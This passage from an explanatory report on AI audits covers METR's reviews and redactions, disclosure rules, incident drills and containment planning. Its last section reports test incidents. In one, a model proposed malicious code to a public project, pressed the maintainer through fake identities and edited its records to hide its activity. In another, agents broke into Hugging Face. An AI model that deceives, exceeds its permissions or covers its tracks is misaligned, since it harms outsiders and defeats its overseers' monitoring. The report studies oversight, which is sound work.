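METR then began to publish reviews of the companies' own safety arguments. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it saw the unredacted text. Anthropic revised the report during the review, and METR published a review of each version, with an appendix explaining how the two reviews differed. If METR had published only a final review, readers might have seen praise for the improved text without learning that the first version had needed improvement.

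For the *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR wrote a private report for each of the four participating companies, and each company approved the non-public information METR could disclose about it. METR then wrote the public report without needing the companies' approval. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response.

One weakness METR disclosed in this process is that any company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its information. The report names four companies, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and then left. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the published results will make the industry look better than it is, much as medical journals made new drugs look better than they were when companies could shelve failed trials.

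The companies could also redact or anonymise their information. METR mentioned these changes only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it described as subjective. Some interesting supporting detail was removed without any note in the text.

METR also softened the report. It dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A careful auditor would drop weak claims anyway, but METR said it made these choices partly because it needs good working relationships with the companies, which an auditor shouldn't have to consider when deciding what to publish. METR stands by its conclusions, and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

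### The critical review of May 2026

METR could still publish serious criticism, as its other report that month shows. The report reviewed Anthropic's case that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6. METR found the survey too small, its questions too coarse and its framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it.

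METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. An audit report should, as METR did, separate whether the developer has proved its case from whether the auditor thinks the system is safe. A reader told only that "METR agreed the risk was very low" would not learn that the developer's evidence was inadequate.

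METR again published an original and an updated review, and recommends that readers use the original. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the updated review anticipated. The criticism therefore seems to have improved the document, though private comments might have done the same.

### The redactions of November 2026

METR had its deepest access so far in the November assessment, which was also the most heavily redacted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic offered material including measurements from training, figures on computing use, test scores of internal models and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether its own findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

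METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk but not most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the protected information.

Readers can see METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR found no bottleneck likely to stop a further increase. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the possible bottlenecks, so an outside economist could not check whether METR had overlooked one. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting the report at all, and suggests that the US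 Congress demand the full version.

On 27 November, the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

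The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He accepted that commercial sensitivity could justify withholding the material from the public, but argued that it didn't justify withholding the material from a committee that would keep it confidential. The committee asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne's distinction is a good one, because Anthropic's stated reason concerns other AI developers, not a committee of MPs. Anthropic could reply that each extra reader makes a leak more likely, and that politicians are harder to bind to secrecy than evaluators working on the company's own computers. But it could address that concern by letting a few members and an adviser read the report in a secure room. A complete refusal is hard to defend when the company describes the findings as serious.

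### What Anthropic and OpenAI can remove or delay

The embedded arrangements of autumn 2026 have their own terms for publication and redaction. Anthropic says it can't veto the reports METR writes from inside the company but can require narrow redactions, and that its other evaluators have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI lets its assessors publish independently, but it can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

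| Question | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the developer remove? | Any non-public information in the November assessment; "narrow" redactions in the embedded work | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
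| What can the evaluator say about it? | That it happened, and whether findings depended significantly on the missing material | How it affects the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them | Whether it meaningfully affected the conclusions |

Apollo's ban on removing a finding merely because it is unfavourable is the best term in the table. It may be hard to enforce, since a developer that wants to hide an embarrassing result can often cite a related trade secret. But the ban makes the developer give a better reason for the redaction, and Apollo can tell readers how the redaction affected its conclusions.

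The restriction on what Transluce can publish about internal models is the most worrying. If Transluce finds that an internal model deceives its users and the released ones don't, the public report could include only the finding about the released models. The board committee would receive both findings, but the public would have to rely on Transluce's right to say that a restriction affected its conclusions, which is a very indirect warning.

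OpenAI also controls what assessors can publish from conversations with its staff. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can use such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects readers from gossip and misunderstandings. But if an engineer told Apollo that a manager had ordered staff to ignore an alarm, and nobody had written the order down, OpenAI would have to confirm the accusation against itself before Apollo could publish it.

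Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency". This right is most useful when an evaluator can be specific. A journalist or regulator who reads "OpenAI declined to confirm two statements about monitoring" knows what to ask about, whereas "some information was unavailable" could describe almost any audit. Transluce intends to document its working conditions under the AEF-1 standard, and has already disclosed that OpenAI is paying for the computing and equipment but not paying Transluce or its staff.

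Delay is easier to justify than redaction because readers eventually get the information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix the problems found before publication. If an auditor finds a phrase that switches off a chatbot's refusals, publishing it immediately would help criminals more than customers. Security researchers have long given software makers time to fix flaws before publishing the details. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally allows 90 days.

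That deadline works because the software maker can't extend it indefinitely. Without a similar limit, an AI developer could delay an audit report until it has replaced the model, then dismiss the findings as out of date. Delay is also hard to justify when there is nothing to fix. For example, waiting three months doesn't make it safer to publish a finding that executives ignored the company's release policy.

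### Does publication change what companies do?

The best evidence that it can comes from older and much simpler AI systems. In 2017 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photo. They published the error rates in early 2018 and named the companies. The products made few mistakes on lighter-skinned men but many on darker-skinned women.

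*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% for Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% for Face++, and from 34.7% to 17.0% for IBM. The paper also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and found error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

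We would expect this pattern if public naming worked, but the study can't prove that it did. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving as well. The three named companies might have been planning new versions anyway, and might have tuned those versions to the kind of photos in the test. Still, the improvements were so large and came so soon after publication that the audit probably had some effect.

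METR's reports lack some features of that audit. The researchers could buy access to the products like any customer, so no company could redact the results. They also reported one number that anyone could compare across companies, whereas METR deliberately avoided such comparisons in May. A frontier audit covers questions that are much harder to reduce to a number, but auditors could publish comparable figures for a few of them, such as how often each company's monitors caught a planted attack.

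New York City's law on automated hiring tools provides much less encouraging evidence. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use such tools to get an independent bias audit every year and post a summary of the results. The audits report an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. US employment regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

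Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for these audits at 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18 employers (under 5%) and notices telling applicants about the tools from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the law applies only to tools that play a large enough part in a decision, and each employer judges whether its own tool does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't cover it, or is ignoring the law.

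Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, but employers with worse results could also have stopped using their tools or decided that the law didn't apply, so the published audits may make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

Enforcement didn't make up for this. In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found that the city department responsible had received only two complaints about these tools between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

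The hiring law covers thousands of employers, many of them unknown to the public, while only a handful of companies build frontier models. If one of these developers didn't publish a report, the omission would be obvious and journalists would ask about it. But a developer that could decide which of its models an audit rule covered would have much the same discretion as employers have under the hiring law. A legislature that wants developers to publish audits should therefore define the covered models itself and give a regulator the staff to look for missing reports without waiting for complaints.

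### How strong is the case for secrecy?

The risk of misuse is the most convincing reason to redact. A report that printed a working jailbreak, or the exact steps by which a model helped with a biological weapon, could cause the harm the audit was meant to prevent. But this risk justifies removing only a small part of most reports. The public can learn that a filter failed in 4% of tests without seeing the requests that got past it.

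Competition is a harder case because it covers much more material. Details of how a developer trains its models have obvious commercial value, and a company that expects auditors to publish them will keep auditors out. There is also a safety argument, which Anthropic relied on in November, that if AI is already speeding up research, describing how could help less careful developers do the same. This is plausible, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would make the same argument, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart without seeing the redacted text.

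Staff may also speak less freely if their words could appear in public. An engineer who doubts a safety test might tell an auditor in private, but not if colleagues, reporters and lawyers will read the comment. An auditor can usually deal with this by removing names and combining several interviews. But in a team of four, everyone may still recognise who said what, so the auditor should sometimes leave out the detail and report only the problem.

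But secrecy stops other experts from finding the auditor's mistakes. METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the November evidence, so more readers might well have helped. Secrecy also protects lenient auditors, because clients and rivals can't see how superficial the work was. Governments also need more than a headline figure to decide whether to regulate how fast AI research accelerates.

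None of the three reasons for secrecy justifies hiding an auditor's conclusion, and only the risk of misuse clearly justifies keeping evidence secret permanently. Training methods lose much of their commercial value as rivals catch up. Most redactions in an audit report could therefore lapse after a set period, perhaps 18 months, unless the developer shows that a passage is still dangerous.

As long as audits are voluntary, stricter disclosure rules could reduce auditors' access. Anthropic might not have shown METR its internal forecasts if METR had been free to publish them, and a heavily redacted report based on good evidence is probably more useful than a fully public one based on the access a customer has. A law requiring access would largely remove this trade-off, because developers could no longer respond to stricter publication terms by refusing to let auditors in.

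### A rule for disputed redactions

California's SB 53 lets developers redact the safety documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The same rule could work equally well for audit reports, but it leaves open who decides when the auditor thinks a redaction is unjustified.

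At present the developer usually decides what to redact. Transluce can take a dispute to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives, and finally to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee is independent of the executives, which helps if they try to hide something from the board. But it is still part of OpenAI, whose secrets and reputation are at stake, so it is poorly placed to decide what the public should know.

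US courts have a better method for disputes over government secrets. When somebody sues for documents under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency normally has to list what it has withheld and give a reason for each item. The documents stay secret while the case runs, but the judge can read them in private and then decide whether the agency must release them.

An audit contract could copy this by naming an arbiter whom both sides accept in advance, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, to serve until a regulator can take over. The developer would mark each proposed redaction and give one of the listed reasons. If the auditor objected, the auditor would publish the rest of the report on time and note that the passage was disputed. The arbiter would read the passage and rule within, say, 20 working days. Where possible, the arbiter would order a substitute instead of a blank,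 such as a range in place of an exact figure.

The developer should have to prove that a redaction is necessary, since it knows what the information is worth and benefits from hiding it. The developer should have no power over what the auditor concludes, how confident the auditor is, or how the auditor describes the access it received. In the November case, an arbiter might well have let Anthropic keep its training figures secret, but could also have asked whether METR's reasoning about bottlenecks could appear without them, which Anthropic was able to decide for itself.

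## What happens in an AI incident drill?

An incident drill tests what a company's staff do once a guardrail has failed, whereas most of an audit concerns whether the guardrails work. The staff respond to an invented failure while observers record their decisions and how long each one takes. Afterwards, the company corrects whatever went wrong. US nuclear plants and large European banks must hold similar exercises. AI developers and governments have held some too, but most of those they have disclosed were discussions, and the public knows very little about how they went.

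### Four kinds of drill

A tabletop exercise is the cheapest kind of drill because participants only discuss a scenario that a facilitator reads out. It takes a few hours, needs almost no engineering, and is useful for exposing disagreements about who is in charge. But if participants say they would go back to last week's filter, the discussion can't show whether that filter still runs.

A functional test checks one procedure by carrying it out. An engineer might restore the old filter on a test copy of the service while a colleague times the work. The engineer could discover that the old filter does not work with the current model, which nobody would have learned from a discussion. The test would reveal little about whether a manager would have approved the change.

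In a full exercise, all teams respond together on live systems. Testers send harmless stand-ins for dangerous requests through the real service, so that real alarms go off and engineers change real settings. Since 2006, Google has run exercises in which it deliberately breaks parts of its systems to see whether staff can recover them. A full exercise gives the best evidence about the whole response, but it costs the most, and a mistake could interrupt service for paying customers.

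A functional test or a full exercise can be unannounced. An unannounced test shows how whoever is on duty responds, perhaps at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. A few trusted managers still have to know about it so they can stop it if it causes damage or a real incident begins. It is a poor first drill because a team that has never practised will mostly learn that it was unprepared.

### How organisers run one

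The organisers start by writing down what the drill should test, in terms specific enough that an observer can say whether it happened. One such goal is "The manager on call can restrict the service within ten minutes without reaching an executive." A goal like "Improve readiness" is too vague to grade.

They then write a scenario that tests those objectives and assign the roles. Participants should normally play themselves, because the drill should show whether the actual head of communications knows whom to call. Other people play outsiders, such as a regulator, a reporter or an angry customer.

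The organisers release new information at planned times, in messages that emergency planners call "injects". These make the drill realistic because in a real incident information arrives late and out of order, and some early reports are wrong. One inject might reveal that the failure began an hour earlier than everyone thought.

Observers record decisions and times but don't help. Soon after the drill, while people still remember why they acted as they did, everyone reviews what happened. The review should produce a list of corrections, each with a named person and a due date. The company then repeats at least the part that went badly, since otherwise it can't know whether the corrections worked.

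### A worked example

Suppose the developer of the chatbot in the earlier examples holds a full exercise. In the scenario, engineers install a new version of the input filter at 14:00 on a Tuesday. It has a fault, and it no longer catches requests for ransomware in several languages. Somebody posts the trick on a forum, and automated accounts begin to make 2,000 attempts a minute. The model's own refusals and the output filter stop 95% of them, so 100 harmful programs get through every minute. (The attackers and the programs are imaginary. The testers use marked phrases that trigger the same alarms.)

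**Detection.** A participant playing a customer reports the problem through the support form at 14:12, but nobody reads the message. At 14:40 a monitoring tool detects an unusual amount of file encryption code and pages the engineer on call.

**Severity rating.** The company rates incidents from 1 (the worst) to 4. The engineer sees only a few dozen flagged answers and chooses 3, so no senior manager hears about it. At 14:55 the organisers show her the forum post, and she changes the rating to 1.

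**Authority to restrict service.** Under the company's plan, only the head of product can restrict the chatbot, and she is on a plane. Her deputy spends almost 20 minutes trying to find out whether he can decide for her. He also has to choose how much to restrict. Shutting down the whole chatbot would certainly stop the harm, but it would cut off millions of people doing nothing wrong. At 15:15 he instead orders staff to go back to the old filter and, until it is working, to block all requests for code in the affected languages.

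**Rollback.** Engineers finish the rollback at 15:30, and the harmful answers stop on the company's own service. An observer then asks about customers who reach the model through a cloud provider. This complication is realistic because developers often sell the same model in several places. Scott notes in *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was also available through Microsoft's and Amazon's platforms. In the drill, the company is lucky because the cloud provider already uses the old filter.

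**Notice to regulators and users.** At 16:30 the organisers announce that a hospital has lost access to its files and that investigators have found code from the chatbot. The legal team has to work out which governments to inform and by when. The communications team drafts a message for customers who have lost a feature, and has to explain the restriction without telling more people about the trick.

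**Restoration.** Before lifting the block, engineers check that the old filter catches a saved set of dangerous requests and doesn't stop too many from a set of ordinary ones. Normal service resumes at 19:00, but the faulty filter stays out of use until somebody repairs it. Staff also search the logs for the accounts that received harmful programs, because stopping new answers does nothing about the ones already sent.

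After the review, the company makes four corrections. The manager on call can now restrict any service for up to 24 hours without asking anyone. Support messages about dangerous answers go to the engineer on call. The previous filter stays ready to switch on, and the company keeps a list of everywhere its models run. Six weeks later it holds another drill with a different fault, and the harmful answers stop after 20 minutes.

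### What each minute costs

Organisers can divide the response into four periods and measure each one separately.

| Measure | Starts when | Ends when | First drill | Second drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | The guardrail fails | Someone on duty receives a warning | 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Time to decide | Someone receives the warning | A person with authority orders a restriction | 35 minutes | 5 minutes |
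| Time to contain | That person gives the order | The harmful answers stop | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Time to restore | The harmful answers stop | Normal service resumes with a checked guardrail | 3.5 hours | 2 hours |

The harm depends on the first three:

harmful outputs = attempts per minute × success rate × minutes until containment

This gives 2,000 × 0.05 × 90 = 9,000 harmful outputs in the first drill and 2,000 × 0.05 × 20 = 2,000 in the second. To get the same reduction without responding faster, the company would have to lower the attackers' success rate from 5% to about 1.1%. That might take months of research, whereas letting the on-call manager restrict the service requires a rule change.

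The formula leaves out the time to restore the feature because the harmful answers have already stopped by then. That time still matters, since a company that takes a week to restore a feature will be more reluctant to restrict it next time.

OpenAI has published comparable targets for its internal work in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, its safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also stop a model's output in its research systems within 35 seconds of an instruction.

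These targets cover training and research, so they don't describe how quickly OpenAI would restrict ChatGPT. If they applied to the example, a team that used all the time allowed would need just over an hour, and about 6,000 harmful outputs would get through. Only about 60 of them would come from the last 35 seconds, so a faster off switch would help much less than a faster alert or decision. The first 30 minutes begin only when the monitoring system flags the activity, so if detection takes a day, the harmful outputs continue for an extra day.

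OpenAI's rule for when the teams are unsure is a good one, because people under pressure tend to wait for more evidence, but it makes unnecessary pauses more likely. Some drills should therefore use a harmless cause, such as a university class studying ransomware, and count a needless shutdown as a mistake. Otherwise the company will train its staff to shut everything down at the first alarm.

### Reporting deadlines

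The reporting deadlines in the EU's code of practice can provide a second way to time the drill. For companies that signed the code's safety chapter, these deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident.

| What the model contributed to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
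| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must also send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. California's SB 53 allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours once it takes effect.

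In the worked example, the faulty filter alone probably doesn't start the EU clock, because nobody has suffered harm yet. The news from the hospital probably does start it, although the legal team may not know which deadline applies. If the hospital can eventually recover its files, the disruption may not be irreversible, so the five-day limit seems to fit better. If a patient dies because of the attack, the ten-day limit applies as well. The safest plan is to work to the shortest plausible deadline and correct the report later.

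An afternoon drill is too short for a two-day wait, so the organisers can ask for a first report by 18:00 using only the facts known by then. This often reveals that nobody has the regulator's contact details or permission to send the report.

None of these deadlines would do much to contain an incident. A model producing 100 harmful outputs a minute would produce 288,000 in two days. Reports let governments warn other developers and possible victims, but the company has to stop the harm itself.

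### What an auditor adds

Companies should run most drills without outsiders, but not all. The people who wrote the response plan often write the scenario for internal drills too. They may unintentionally choose a failure that the plan already covers, or schedule the drill for a morning when the most experienced engineer is at work.

An auditor who writes the scenario can look for a failure that the plan doesn't cover. If the auditor has access to records of past incidents, a near miss would make a good starting point. The auditor can also test parts of the response that staff wouldn't think to include, such as by reporting a fault through the public form and timing how long a person takes to answer. Scott describes a researcher who reported a weakness in Claude Opus 4.6 through Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that rewards people for finding flaws, and received only automated replies.

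Observing the drill matters as much as the scenario. People misjudge how long things took, especially when busy, so a manager who hesitated for half an hour may remember ten minutes. An auditor can take the times from system logs and compare them with what staff say in the review. Months later, the auditor can check whether the company made the corrections it promised.

One objection is that staff will treat an audited drill as an exam. They may hide mistakes or stick to the written plan when it is clearly failing, and the company may press for an easy scenario if it expects the result to become public. Practising in private reduces this problem because staff can make most of their mistakes there. The auditor could then observe one drill a year and publish the type of drill, the four times and the number of overdue corrections, but not the weakness the drill exploited. As with any other part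 of an audit, nobody who helped write the response plan should judge the drill.

### AI exercises to date

The US government held its first AI incident exercise with private companies in June 2024. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA, brought more than 50 experts from government and industry to a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, for a four-hour tabletop exercise about a cybersecurity incident involving an AI system. CISA held a second exercise that September at the San Francisco offices of the AI company Scale AI, with a scenario set in the financial sector.

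CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* explains that the exercises were meant to find out how companies and governments could share information and work together in AI cybersecurity incidents. CISA used the lessons in a guide it published in January 2025. The exercises were mainly about who should share information with whom. Nobody had to restrict a running model, and CISA didn't publish response times or grades for the companies.

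OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out a plan for safety drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year. The company wanted staff to build "muscle memory" for emergencies, and wanted to learn whether its default response would withstand the pressures of its business and culture. This was a sensible aim, because a team that would willingly pause a model in theory may hesitate during a product launch, and the effect of commercial pressure is hard to test in any other way.

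OpenAI backed away from this promise in April 2025, when the list of changes in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) included the words "Deprioritize safety drills". OpenAI said it was moving to a more durable approach of continuously attacking and assessing its own safeguards. Continuous testing is better than a yearly drill at finding weak guardrails, but it doesn't show whether managers would act when one failed. OpenAI could have done both. The framework does list the time needed to patch a newly discovered jailbreak as one possible measure of a safeguard, and a drill is a good way to measure that time before a real attack.

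OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes a response plan for AI safety incidents. It covers detection, severity, containment, reports to authorities and, "if needed", a review afterwards. It does not mention drills. In August OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, so the promise of drills could return.

Responsibility for drills is also less clear than it was. The 2023 framework assigned them to OpenAI's preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded that team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

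Teams at OpenAI "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", a spokesperson said in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). That sounds like a tabletop exercise. OpenAI didn't say how often it holds these exercises, who observes them or what it has changed as a result. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), in September the company began to introduce a new internal process for reporting safety problems, which could shorten the time to detect them if staff use it.

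Anthropic similarly promised in the October 2024 version of its safety policy to run exercises for incidents such as the theft of model weights or a severe jailbreak, which might require it to restrict access. When Curi asked about its scenario planning two years later, Anthropic declined to comment.

The planning Curi describes at AI companies is mostly political. Executives expect a large cyberattack or similar event to turn the public against them, and they are preparing mainly by educating members of Congress. Companies have good reason to plan for that, and legislators will need accurate information in a crisis, but it would be odd for a company to rehearse a congressional hearing more thoroughly than a shutdown.

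Research organisations have run exercises for governments too. In one that the RAND Corporation described in 2025, participants played senior US officials responding to cyberattacks by AI agents that nobody seemed to control. An exercise like this can show officials which decisions they haven't prepared for, but it can't test whether an AI company would give them accurate facts in time.

### The grades for containment plans

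In 2026 Guidelight AI Standards, a group that sets and assesses safety standards, graded five AI companies on their published plans for containing a model that acts against its developer. It wanted to know what each company would cut off and when it would take the model offline completely. Scott reports that OpenAI got the highest grade, 3 out of 5, mostly because it had recently paused some of its work after a real incident and had described the steps. Anthropic and Meta got the lowest grades, and Guidelight found no evidence that Meta had any plan.

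The grades measure what companies have published, so a company would do badly if it kept an excellent plan secret, and could do well with a detailed plan that its staff had never read. Guidelight's head and its chief scientist, Steven Adler, both used to work at OpenAI, but OpenAI's grade of 3 out of 5 doesn't suggest favouritism.

Adler was surprised by how little the companies had said about handling a real escape, and described a company without a public plan as "winging it". That goes further than the evidence, since a company may have a plan it hasn't published. Companies also have a legal reason to promise little. Scott cites a lawyer who told TechCrunch that breaking a very specific promise could count as deceptive marketing.

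A company that fears promising to contain any incident within 20 minutes could instead let an auditor report that containment took 20 minutes in a drill last March. That is a statement about the past, so it can't become a broken promise. Customers would also learn more from it than from a plan.

### Exercises at nuclear plants and banks

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US regulators began to require emergency exercises at nuclear plants. In a full exercise, plant staff respond to a simulated accident while state and local authorities practise protecting the people who live nearby. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) evaluates the plant's staff, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) evaluates the state and local authorities.

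The NRC also requires plant staff to be able to recognise and declare an emergency within 15 minutes after signs of one become available, and to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring it. It tracks the share of these decisions that staff make correctly and on time, mostly in drills, and increases its oversight of a plant whose share falls below 90%. An AI regulator could easily copy this measure.

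European bank tests are closer to a real attack. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms chosen by regulators to undergo "threat-led" tests. Specialists first study which criminals or governments might attack the bank and how. Testers then use those methods against its live systems for at least 12 weeks. Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test, so the staff who defend the systems respond as they would to a real attack. Afterwards the testers and defenders review the test together.

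| | US nuclear plants | Large EU banks | OpenAI's 2023 plan for drills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | A full exercise every two years, with smaller drills in between | At least every three years, unless the regulator changes the interval | A recommended minimum of once a year |
| Evaluator | The NRC and FEMA | Testers report the weaknesses; the regulator confirms that the test followed the rules | OpenAI |
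| Consequence of failure | Corrections, and sometimes a repeat; the NRC can close a plant that leaves serious gaps in its preparedness for more than four months | No pass mark, but the bank must give the regulator a plan to fix the weaknesses | None stated |
| Publication | Evaluation reports are generally public | Results are confidential | None promised |

The difference in publication makes sense. People who live near a reactor need to know whether the evacuation plan works, and the report would be of little use to a saboteur, whereas a detailed report on a bank's weaknesses would be very useful to a thief. Both concerns apply to AI drills, which favours publishing the times but not the methods of attack.

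AI companies would need to practise more often than either industry. A reactor changes very little in two years, but a developer may release several models in that time and change its filters every week. Testing the rollback procedure takes about an hour, so engineers could do it at every major release and hold a full exercise once a year. Drills for an open-weight model would have to focus on warnings and helping potential victims, because the developer can't recall the model.

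### Do drills improve real responses?

The evidence for emergency exercises is encouraging but weaker than expected for such a common practice. Most studies ask participants whether they feel better prepared. They usually say yes, which may only mean that they feel more confident. Researchers would need many similar emergencies to measure the effect properly, but nuclear accidents and catastrophic AI failures are too rare.

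Childbirth drills provide better data. At Southmead Hospital in Bristol, staff practised on a mannequin for births in which the baby's shoulder gets stuck. Tim Draycott and his colleagues reported in 2008 that injuries to the baby fell from 9.3% of these births before the training to 2.3% afterwards. Staff also used the recommended techniques much more often, so it is more plausible that the training caused the improvement. But other things at the hospital may have changed over the same years.

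In a later randomised trial, twelve Scottish maternity units introduced, at different times, a course developed by the Bristol team. The researchers found no clear effect on the share of babies in poor condition five minutes after birth. The trial measured a much broader outcome than the Bristol study, so the two results don't contradict each other. They suggest that practising a specific procedure can improve how people carry it out, but that copying a training course doesn't guarantee better results overall.

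IBM's 2022 study of data breaches put the average cost of a breach at $3.26 million for organisations that had a response team and tested their response plan, compared with $5.92 million for those with neither a team nor a tested plan. This difference almost certainly exaggerates the benefit of drills. Companies that test their plans probably also have better security and more money, and part of the difference must come from having a response team rather than from testing the plan.

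A drill can also identify a problem that then goes uncorrected. In October 2016 the British government held Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic. The report concluded that the country's plans and capacity were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. Many of its recommendations were still unfinished when Covid-19 arrived in 2020. The government published the report only in October of that year, after a newspaper obtained it. An auditor who could publish the number of overdue corrections would at least have made the delay harder to ignore.

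The most common objection to drills is that they become scripted. Staff learn what the organisers tend to ask and prepare for it, and managers may come to prefer drills that go well. This is true of many corporate exercises, and nuclear industry drills also became predictable despite having independent evaluators. Most of their scenarios ended in a large release of radiation, so participants could guess what was coming and might have been slow to recognise an accident that developed differently. In 2011 the NRC changed its rules to require more varied scenarios over an eight-year cycle, including an attack on the plant, an emergency that worsens very quickly, and one with little or no release.

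AI companies could make incident drills less scripted by varying which guardrail fails, which staff are on duty and whether the alarm is real. Secret scenarios from an auditor and occasional unannounced drills would also help. A company can also detect scripted drills by comparing containment times. If a team contains every announced failure in 20 minutes but needs 90 for an unannounced one, the company should plan for 90 minutes.

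## What have outside investigations of AI incidents found?

In July 2026, AI models under test acted against outsiders in two separate incidents. A model that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing tried to get malicious code into a real software project, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Organizations other than the developer investigated both incidents and learned a good deal about what the models did. In the OpenAI case, the investigators learned much less about why staff took so long to stop the agents, because that question was outside their agreed scope.

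### The AI Security Institute's test

AISI is a government body that tests frontier models. In this test, models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. To measure the most the models could do, AISI gave them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

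AISI's *Incident Report* dates the harmful behaviour to 25–28 July. In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project, then used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change.

AISI's security team noticed the behaviour on the morning of 28 July, up to three days after it began, when general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving the test system. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. A stranger's caution, rather than AISI's response, had kept the code out of the project.

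AISI published its first account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. It had reviewed all 122 runs and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI found no resulting harm. The 21% isn't a reliable failure rate, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

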